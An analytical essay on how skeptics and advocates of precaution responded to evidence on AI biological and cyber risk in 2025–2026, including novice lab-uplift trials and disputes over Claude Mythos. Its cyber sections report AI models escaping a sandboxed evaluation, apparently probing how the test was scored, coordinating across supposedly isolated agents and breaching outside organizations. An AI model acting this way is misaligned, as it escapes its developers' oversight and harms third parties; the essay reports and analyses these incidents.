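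But the test did address part of what skeptics meant by tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio distinguish judgment that experts could write down but usually don't from bodily skill, such as a steady hand, and from knowledge that a team shares. The test mostly measures judgment, and o3 had plenty of it. Jasper Götting, one of the test's developers, suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in their head without years of experience.

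Part of Lentzos and colleagues' argument was that work with living organisms takes long trial and error. A model that can explain why an experiment failed should shorten this process, so a skeptic who used that argument had reason to become somewhat less skeptical. It is harder to say how much less, because practicing virologists succeed in the laboratory even though they score 22 percent on the test. Their success must depend on a lot that the test doesn't measure.

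Moulange told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that the result had persuaded some skeptics but not others. Those who changed their minds had expected the barrier to last a few more years. The others are often experts in biosecurity or security studies who don't follow AI closely. They still tell him that AI will never overcome the barrier, and they have never heard of the test when he mentions it. They can't have raised their demands in response to a result they didn't know about, but they are repeating a claim without checking it.

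### Novices in a real laboratory

The first large trial in a real laboratory appeared in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Earlier trials of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

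The team randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using chatbots, so that the two groups began with similar skills. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in an equipped laboratory on five harmless tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to choose their own methods and materials and couldn't ask other people for help. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

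Before the work started, the team registered its main measure as the number of people who would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about 76 percent of the time.

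Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gave the results for each task in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
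| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these gaps was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Growing cells came closest to significance, and people with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63 percent of those without, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

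Few people finished the core tasks, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, but only 6.6 percent succeeded without it. At that rate, they calculated, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12 percent. A null result from this trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

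The team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 percent of novices complete a task without AI, about 14 percent would complete it with AI, though the true figure could be from 7 to 26 percent. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure registered in advance. It suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices a little, and it makes a threefold gain unlikely.

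Records of how people worked suggest why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on the DNA assembly task.

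### How each side read the trial

The result surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 percent, and virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent.

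Three months later, 65 of the forecasters, now knowing the result, again estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The trial had found less uplift than most people expected, which by itself is no reason to raise an estimate, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. By their own median estimate, the risk would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without.

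Some readers took the null result as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing this work. Others thought the 2025 models weren't good enough. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND examined the question using the participants' chat logs and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They concentrated on the DNA task, whose first step, choosing materials, can be done entirely on a computer.

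In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that some used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people attempted the manual part with a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41 percent of that group, compared with 21 percent of the original 56. The chatbots often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

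This weakens the view that novices failed because they lacked manual skill. It is weaker evidence that a new trial would find more uplift. The 29 who chose correctly may have been the more able participants, who would have done better at the bench anyway. Checking a new model's advice shows how good the advice is, but not what a novice would do with it. Before the trial, good scores on written tests had led many experts to expect novices to get more out of the 2025 models than they did.

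In the same month as the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper reports this as a 4.16-fold gain, which appears to be a ratio of odds, since 17 is only a little over three times 5. On the long-form virology problems, novices with and without AI scored about the same (0.53 and 0.58). But novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

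*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher, calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to study the risk empirically. Together, the studies support an objection skeptics had made since at least 2024, because a large gain on written and computer problems did not lead to a clear gain in the laboratory. The trial could have contradicted the skeptics but did not, although it was too small to determine how much AI helped.

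### The case that basic skills were never the barrier

In October 2026 Jia and colleagues argued that people who rely on tacit knowledge as a safeguard lump together skills of very different difficulty. Someone can learn to handle small volumes of liquid in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argued that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, enter iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer living organisms.

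The February trial gives this view some support, since 55 percent of novices with only the internet grew cells, a task that people usually learn from a mentor. But only 18 percent assembled the DNA and 12 percent produced the virus. The forecasts are also a reason for caution about the judgment of people who already have the skill. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but the virologists in the forecasting survey also knew the work well, and they expected 30 percent of novices to succeed without AI, when only 6.6 percent did.

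If novices can learn the necessary skills in a few weeks from videos and classes, a chatbot that teaches those skills adds little extra risk. That would be a reason to worry more about biological weapons in general and to guard the materials, but it would not by itself justify restricting chatbots. Jia and colleagues left for a later article the question of how AI changes the barrier.

### Applying the three questions to both camps

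The skeptics whose demands are on record have been fairly consistent. None of them had said that a written test would be enough. The computer study satisfied the first of 1a3orn's two principles, substitution, for certain problems. Nobody has yet satisfied the second by showing that missing information is a serious obstacle. Peppin and colleagues asked for evidence on every step of an attack at a time when the results favored their side. Righetti had described his final demand, a laboratory trial, eight months before o3 beat the virologists, although his sequence of harder and harder tests looks like rising demands when he tells it in order.

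Skeptics who cite the February trial as evidence that AI adds little risk accept that such a trial can measure the risk. If a repeat with newer models finds a large gain, they can't fairly dismiss it on the grounds that the volunteers were students or the virus was harmless, since both were also true of the February trial.

Other objections are less simple, because the same flaw can strengthen a null result and weaken a positive one, or the reverse. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. This makes a null result more reassuring, because novices failed even with that help, and a positive result less alarming. The ban on asking other people for help has the opposite effect, because a real attacker could ask anyone. A skeptic may therefore reasonably say that a positive result in a supplied laboratory would not be enough, but they should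 say so now, while the only large result is a null one that favors their view.

Proponents of precaution have mostly responded to the February trial by pointing to newer models. Hong and colleagues made this point themselves, put "Mid-2025" in their title, and warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Like Daniel's, the objection is reasonable, but people can raise it after every trial. Luca Righetti, who helped run this one, noted that companies launched four new leading models during it. Writing for METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, he proposed running such trials about every six months. The trial had cost $1.9 million, but he thought finding people able to run one was the bigger obstacle. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models by late November 2026, so the claim that newer models help novices in the laboratory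 remained untested.

Another explanation is that the volunteers didn't know how to use the models well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what has gone wrong. In 2024 Righetti had noted that critics might object to a positive result on a written test on similar grounds, because a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. After the trial, the same point became a reason to think the models could do more than the volunteers got out of them. Both uses can be right, since novices may be bad at using AI now and better at it later. However, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check.

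Righetti's response shows that a proponent can accept an unwelcome result. He wrote that the trial suggested a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests, and that several people had revised their estimates somewhat downward. He also said a future trial finding a gain of, say, 15 percentage points would make the consequences for biosecurity and policy easier to understand, but he did not tie a particular restriction to that figure. In 2024 he thought a model that failed a test was probably safe. By 2026 he had added that a trial can underestimate a model, because people take time to learn to use it and outside developers may take months to build tools around it. He still wanted companies to develop safeguards before a trial showed an urgent need, since safeguards also take months to build.

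### From novices to trained biologists

As the novice results came back weak, some people who worry about the risk argued that researchers had been testing the wrong people. Someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one problem may get more from a chatbot than a beginner who is stuck on everything, because the graduate knows what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues offered this difference as one reason their result was so unlike the success that trained researchers have reported with AI.

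The evidence that AI helps trained people is positive, but it comes only from written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists with doctorates gained more from GPT-4 than students did, although neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorate-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In another trial, which Anthropic reported in 2026 and which had 33 participants, trained biologists averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. That gain was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

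These trials are open to the objection that skeptics raised against the Virology Capabilities Test. Biologists already have some of the manual skill that novices lack, so a better plan may help them more, but nobody appears to have run a randomized trial of trained biologists in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes junior researchers who successfully edited genes with the help of an AI system called CRISPR-GPT. A success like this measures uplift only if similar researchers attempt the same work without the system. Righetti called for pilot studies to begin at once, while noting that experts are harder to recruit than students, that success in original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and that the work itself may be dangerous.

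Concern about trained people predates the February result. OpenAI's first study, two years earlier, included biologists with doctorates, and Anthropic's 2025 trial also came before the novice result was public. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed in early 2026 said they still worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that people should be "deeply concerned" about AI helping even a state such as Russia build something worse than anything seen before, and he cited the Soviet Union's biological weapons program as proof that states had wanted such weapons. He remained concerned about less capable groups too, saying that AI could now help correct some of the mistakes that foiled past terrorist attempts.

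People who worried about both novices and trained people from the start are correcting their view when they give more weight to trained people after a weak novice result. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised both concerns in a January 2026 essay that Transformer quotes. He warned that AI could give skill to "malicious (but otherwise average) people" and that experts might be able to do more damage than before. The February trial is evidence against the first claim, at least for mid-2025 models, but provides little evidence about the second. Someone who had argued only from the number of novices has changed their argument if they now argue only from experts without conceding anything.

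The two concerns also imply different amounts of risk. Thirty years of American biology degrees at the 2022 rate would produce about 4 million graduates, compared with roughly 260 million American adults. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause a mass killing, that would be about 4 graduates and 260 adults. For the graduates to account for as much risk as everyone else, each of them would have to be about 65 times as likely to succeed. This may well be true, since most novices would fail. But the argument that AI is dangerous because it puts weapons within reach of millions of people doesn't apply to a few thousand specialists, who could do a lot of harm but very rarely want to.

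Trained people may still be the right ones to test first. If they gain from a new model before novices do, a trial with biologists would give earlier warning than another trial with students. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* gives another reason to start with experts: AI agents could let them test and improve far more designs than before. No trial with beginners could confirm or refute that claim, because it is about the worst that a capable person could do.

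The newest company tests involve no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes evaluations that OpenAI published in November 2026. One used 21 results that academics had not yet made public to test whether the model could predict which hypotheses experiments would support. Another measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, using harmless organisms, the model could carry out on its own. If models could run real laboratory equipment, a user's lack of manual skill would matter less. But a simulation is no closer to a real laboratory than a written test is, so a skeptic who again objects that the test did not take place in a real laboratory is not demanding more than before.

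Shifting the concern from novices to trained biologists also makes restrictions more disruptive. A filter that keeps beginners from getting help with a dangerous procedure inconveniences few people, but one strict enough to stop a skilled virologist would also hinder the many virologists who work on vaccines and treatments. Proponents of the stricter filter therefore need evidence about trained people, which the novice trials can't supply even if a later one finds a large effect.

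## Did demands change as cyber results and incidents came in?

Cyber is a better place than biology to see whether skeptics and proponents of precaution keep to their demands when evidence arrives, because they have had no AI-enabled biological attack to examine. In cyber, by contrast, AI companies disclosed between November 2025 and August 2026 that their models had broken into outside organizations, first on behalf of human spies and later during tests that went wrong.

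Few people had said publicly beforehand what evidence about cyber risk they wanted. Among those who had, Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of marginal risk, and Casado wanted something as new as internet worms had once been. The most prominent doubters of 2026 were other people, who mostly explained what evidence they wanted while criticizing the evidence they had.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

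In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for spying. The company had detected the operation in mid-September and called it "a fundamental shift". The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic, AI performed 80 to 90 percent of the campaign.

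Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more modest account in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the hardest part of the operation was building the system that directed Claude, which people had done. People also picked each target and checked Claude's output at four or more stages, because the model sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a discovery. Klein still found the case worrying, and estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

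PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* described doubts about the percentage, which could measure the share of labor automated or the share of steps that Claude carried out. A share of labor would fit Klein's estimate, since automating 90 percent of ten people's work leaves enough for one person. A share of steps would be much less informative, because choosing a target and checking a result take few steps but are important. Neither measure includes the work of building the system.

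Most of the criticism concerned missing evidence. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other companies check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained of this and said the techniques were all off the shelf and defenders could already detect them. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to firms and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may have satisfied those firms, but public critics still could not check the evidence themselves.

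The critics were applying an existing standard. SC Media noted that disclosures of major incidents often include technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies, and that such confirmation can take time. Beaumont could have made the same complaint about a report on hackers who used no AI.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, came closest to demanding evidence. She credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Her question concerned marginal risk, and the published account left it unanswered. She did not say that any restriction should depend on the answer.

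Reports of human misuse continued. A catalog entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 tracked groups, though the title refers to misuse in general, not only hacking. Analysts at the security company Sophos found an attacker who ran a dozen AI agents and produced in days a set of tools that would have taken weeks (*When the attacker is an AI agent*). Sophos sells protection against such attackers, so it has a reason to publicize them, but its comparison of days with weeks is the kind of detail Easterly had asked for.

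### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. The company gave access to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, so they could repair their own software first. By Anthropic's account, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, one of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

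The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had switched off some of the protections a real attacker would face, that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. He concluded that it was a proof of concept and not an immediate threat.

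The second objection rests largely on an experiment by Aisle, a security company. Its researchers tested eight existing models, all cheap and open, on a flaw that Anthropic had advertised, and all eight spotted it. But the researchers had shown the models the faulty code, often with a hint, and the hard part is finding that code in a large body of code. They acknowledged that their result was an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. They argued that a well-designed system around a small model would narrow the search in the same way, but a reader who quoted this passage beneath an article on Mythos pointed out that they had not demonstrated that step.

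So Anthropic and Aisle had each made the task easier than a real attack. Marcus mentioned both simplifications. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, took only Aisle's result at face value. NewsX reported that he replied to a post from Aisle with "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion".

Even if small models could do everything Mythos did, this would not be reassuring. Mythos would add little marginal risk, so withholding it would achieve little, but anyone with a cheap model would already have the ability that alarmed Anthropic.

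In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport argued that AI's cyber abilities were improving gradually. He pointed out that GPT-4 had exploited 87 percent of the known flaws that researchers gave it in 2024, and that Anthropic had already reported more than 500 serious flaws found by its earlier model Opus 4.6. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent. Newport called this solid incremental progress.

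The same scores look different as failure rates, which fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent. The Firefox result, 181 attacks compared with two, suggests a much bigger jump. All of these numbers came from Anthropic, and Newport reasonably concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier was blunter. In an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, he said the evidence "right now" was that Mythos might not be a step change. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie asked how often the model had raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 percent of 198 cases, but not how many harmless pieces of code it had flagged. Schneier and Lie argued that a model producing thousands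 of false alarms would still need skilled people to sort them. They also asked for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures and funded access for academics. They did not object to Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, which they called "evidence of seriousness".

Others doubted that finding flaws mattered much. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, that companies already have a pile of known flaws they never fix. Anthropic had said that more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos found remained unpatched. Defenders might therefore gain little from a longer list, but attackers benefit from flaws that nobody fixes. Marc Andreessen questioned whether Anthropic was withholding the model for safety or because it lacked the computing power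 to serve everyone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, then supplied some of the independent checking that Newport wanted. In its tests, Mythos Preview carried out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish in 3 of 10 runs. An attacker who could make five attempts, each with the same 30 percent chance, would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time. But a real company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, so the result does not show that the model could get through a well-defended network. A complete attack goes beyond isolated flaws, so the result bears on Marcus's first objection, but it does not provide the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie had asked for.

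Two months after the announcement, Anthropic added safeguards and released Mythos to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took this as proof that the warning had been hype. He wrote that the world had not ended, and that some of the people behind the 2019 warning about GPT-2 had repeated the same routine of scare, hype and release. His suspicion has some precedent. But Anthropic would also have waited and added safeguards before releasing the model if it had been right in April, so the release alone can't show whether the warning was exaggerated.

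Marcus and Schneier also show that doubting a warning does not mean opposing restrictions. In April, Marcus bet in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but he also called for government oversight of releases and an international agency. He is therefore not a skeptic in the sense used here. He wanted regulation because outsiders could not tell a justified warning from an advertisement.

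### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI-driven intruder had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the intruder was two of its own models, one of them unreleased. They had escaped from a test in which OpenAI ran them on a set of hacking exercises with their safety filters off and supposedly no internet access. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the models' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the attack went on for days without OpenAI noticing.

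At first, most accounts held that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. In an independent investigation published on August 26, METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that hundreds of the agents joined the attack.

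The evidence this time was much better than in November 2025, because the victim published a technical account, the developer confessed, and an outside organization investigated. Critics of the espionage report had asked for technical detail and independent confirmation, and they now had both, though for a different event. Pixel Envy's blog post *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* argued that doubting such news is good, but that a good skeptic follows the evidence, and Hugging Face appeared to have provided plenty.

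Some people still dismissed the breach. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton collected replies he had received on Bluesky. Some called the breach a marketing stunt, some said that software without intentions is nothing to worry about, and some said the models were only repeating hacker stories from their training data. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answered that a marketing stunt was unlikely because OpenAI had lost control of its models and law enforcement was involved. He also argued that a company whose data is being stolen has little reason to care whether the thief is sentient. But he was mostly answering anonymous users, and the better-known doubters accepted that the breach had happened and disagreed about what it meant.

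### What the named doubters said next

Marcus changed his assessment of the danger in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, writing that the breach "shows that Anthropic’s Mythos is no fluke". In April he had called Mythos an incremental improvement, and as late as June he had accused Anthropic of playing the media. He kept his objection about missing protections, noting that OpenAI had disabled safeguards that might have prevented the attack, which made the incident a kind of upper bound. But he also expected such safeguards to leak, and he now wanted the industry to slow down or pause, with companies liable for the harm they cause. He changed his view in response to evidence, in the direction that his earlier support for regulation would suggest.

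Schneier became more worried too, but came to a nearly opposite conclusion about policy. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) called the breach a security failure that OpenAI had turned into publicity, "but the implications are real". He wrote that AI cyberattack is the new normal. In April he and Lie had called it sensible to give large software vendors access to Mythos first. But in August he described limits on access, export controls, mandatory kill switches and research pauses as "all futile", because they mostly stop at national borders and do not reach models that people run on their own computers. He wanted the US government to promise not to ban models with strong cyber abilities, because defenders need them.

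In April, Schneier doubted that Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed. His August objection would stand even if every claim were true, so he had stopped relying on a demand for evidence rather than raising it. This objection is close to Andreessen's 2023 position, and a proponent of precaution can answer it only by showing that a particular control would work.

One factual claim in Schneier's case for futility can still be tested. He wrote that "lots of models could have done the same thing", citing Aisle's experiment and Kimi K3, a free and open Chinese model that he said rivals its American competitors. But finding a flaw in code that someone hands to the model is a small part of what OpenAI's models did. His claim would be much stronger if a small open model completed the same exercises in a test environment that contained it.

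The breach also weakens Schneier and Lie's April argument that a model with many false alarms would still need skilled people to sort good results from bad. Most of the models' actions against Hugging Face failed, yet they got in without anyone sorting the failures. A model that can test its own attacks doesn't need a low error rate if failed attempts have few consequences. Failing did carry some risk here, because Hugging Face detected the intruders.

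LeCun kept his conclusion but gave a new reason for it. In an October interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents and blamed them on people. He called the incidents "totally preventable", as Constantin (2026) reported from the interview in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. LeCun said that the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, that their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

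LeCun may be right that the agents got out because their test environment was badly built. But that does not explain how they then got into Hugging Face, and in April he had dismissed alarm about what a model could do to other people's software. An attacker using such a model would not put it in a test environment at all. His explanation therefore addresses safety at the laboratories, but not the April question about capability.

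Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, also blamed people, but drew the opposite conclusion about regulation. In The Indian Express's *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*, she objected to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's description of AI agents as willing to cheat and deceive. She argued that such behavior is evidence about the developer's testing and safeguards, not evidence that the software has a will of its own. She therefore called for mandatory testing before release, duties to report incidents, and liability. Her disagreement with LeCun about regulation can't come from their diagnosis, which they shared.

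Newport's reply is harder to classify. In April he had found no evidence yet that Mythos significantly changed the security situation. In July he wrote in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that the models had done "exactly the kinds of things" that the exercises are designed for, and he blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". He cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a breakaway hacking incident and that some of its staff were unsurprised. He also told cybersecurity workers that their world was "rapidly shifting".

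Newport's view may be consistent, since he had said in April that language models had been causing security problems for years. But he discounted the April result because nobody had verified it, then found nothing fundamentally surprising in a more serious incident that the victim had confirmed. One of his readers objected that an event can be both expected and serious, and that it was a mistake to dismiss an attack on this scale as sloppiness. Newport has not named a result that would surprise him.

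In April, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, reported that small, cheap open models recovered much of Mythos's analysis, though a reader of Newport's article said he was passing on Aisle's experiment. After an OpenAI agent attacked his company, he called the attack "unprecedented" and demanded that OpenAI release the agent's full records and give $100 million in computing resources for cyber defense (Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). In August he told CBS News (*CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*) that engineers had made mistakes, that autonomous attacks must stay illegal, and that companies should have to disclose them.

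He did not change his mind about open models, which are his company's business. He argued that keeping powerful models private is no solution, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was itself unreleased. He also pointed out that when his staff tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, the safeguards blocked them, and they turned to an open model of Chinese origin. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no company to defend, made the same point in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), calling the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts security.

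| Who | On Mythos, spring 2026 | After the July breach | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Overblown, but governments should oversee releases | Mythos was "no fluke"; slow down or pause | His view of the danger; his policy went further the same way |
| Schneier | Mostly marketing hype; wanted audits and disclosure | Implications are real; controls are futile | His view of the danger, and his view of limiting access |
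| LeCun | Self-delusion | No concerns; blames badly built test environments | Only his reason |
| Newport | No evidence yet of a significant change | Security is shifting fast, but nothing surprising happened | Slightly more weight on the danger to security |
| Delangue | Small open models recovered much of the same analysis | Unprecedented; wants mandatory disclosure and more open models | His sense of the danger, but not his view of open models |

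Nobody in the table responded to the breach by asking for stronger proof that AI can carry out attacks. Those whose positions changed took the ability more seriously. The remaining disagreement is about blame and remedies, which incidents of this kind do little to settle.

### More tests that reached real organizations

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organizations during tests. Anthropic said the model had internet access because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

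Also in April, Marcus and others were objecting that the Mythos demonstration was too artificial. Some of the evidence that could have informed that argument may already have existed, or was produced soon afterward, but the public learned of it more than three months later. Casper and colleagues had warned of this kind of silence in 2025, and Delangue's call for mandatory disclosure would address it.

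The Anthropic cases also suggest that Newport's explanation is incomplete. He had blamed the July breach on OpenAI's recklessness in its race with Anthropic, but Anthropic turned out to have lost track of its own tests. LeCun's broader charge that AI labs are poor at security fits the two companies' records better. The Anthropic incidents are weaker evidence than the July breach that a model can escape, because Claude had internet access by mistake. But they are further evidence that models can get into the systems of organizations that never agreed to a test.

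### Misuse by people, or misbehavior by models?

The original warning was that people would use AI to commit cyberattacks, but in the test incidents no person wanted the attack. The warning combines three claims: that a model can carry out a serious attack, that a malicious person can get it to do so, and that such people will try. Whether the incidents support the warning depends on which claim is meant.

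The July breach is strong evidence for the first claim because it hit a real company, Hugging Face, with real defenses, whereas most earlier evidence had come from benchmarks and simulations. It is much weaker evidence for the second claim because OpenAI had removed the safeguards that public users would face. Marcus made this point. Schneier made it too, but emphasized that nobody can impose such safeguards on an open model. Someone who believes that open models will soon match the ones OpenAI was testing should therefore give the breach more weight as a warning about misuse. The breach provides no evidence for the third claim.

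The 2025 espionage campaign is nearly the reverse of the July case. Malicious people sought Claude's help and got it despite the safeguards. But people still built the system, chose the targets and checked the results, so the campaign is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. Together, the two cases cover all three claims. No single case known by early October 2026 did so, because none involved human attackers directing models as capable and independent as those in July.

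A skeptic might now ask for such a case. That would be a new demand from someone who had wanted only proof that models could attack a real organization on their own, because they already have that proof. Someone who had asked for harm from human misuse could point out that the July breach does not qualify. Casado's demand for something as new as internet worms is vague enough that one could argue it has or hasn't been met. People have long broken into companies, but no earlier software had planned and carried out an intrusion over several days without anyone directing it.

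Proponents of precaution also have to say whether they fear models acting outside their instructions or outsiders misusing them, because the two dangers call for different measures. If the worry is that models act outside their instructions, the remedy is for the developer to improve containment, monitor more closely and report honestly. Limits on who may use a model would not have stopped the July breach, since one of the models was unreleased and both were in their developer's own tests. A proponent who cites the breach to support limits on public access also needs the premise that outsiders could obtain a comparable model without its safeguards. That premise is plausible for open models, but the breach does not establish it.

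## How did each side respond to the 2025 precautionary designations?

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their own models over biological risk, before anyone had published a large laboratory trial with novices. Both companies said they had not shown that the models were dangerous. They made precautionary designations, treating a model as having reached a capability threshold because they could not rule it out. Proponents of precaution can say that companies with products to sell took the danger seriously, while skeptics can say that even the companies had no proof.

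### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic designed AI Safety Level 3 for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy requires Level 3 safeguards when a model reaches that threshold or when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards, it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them and might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. In its *System Card* (2025), the test report released with the model, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot clearly rule out" the risk and called its decision "a precautionary, provisional action".

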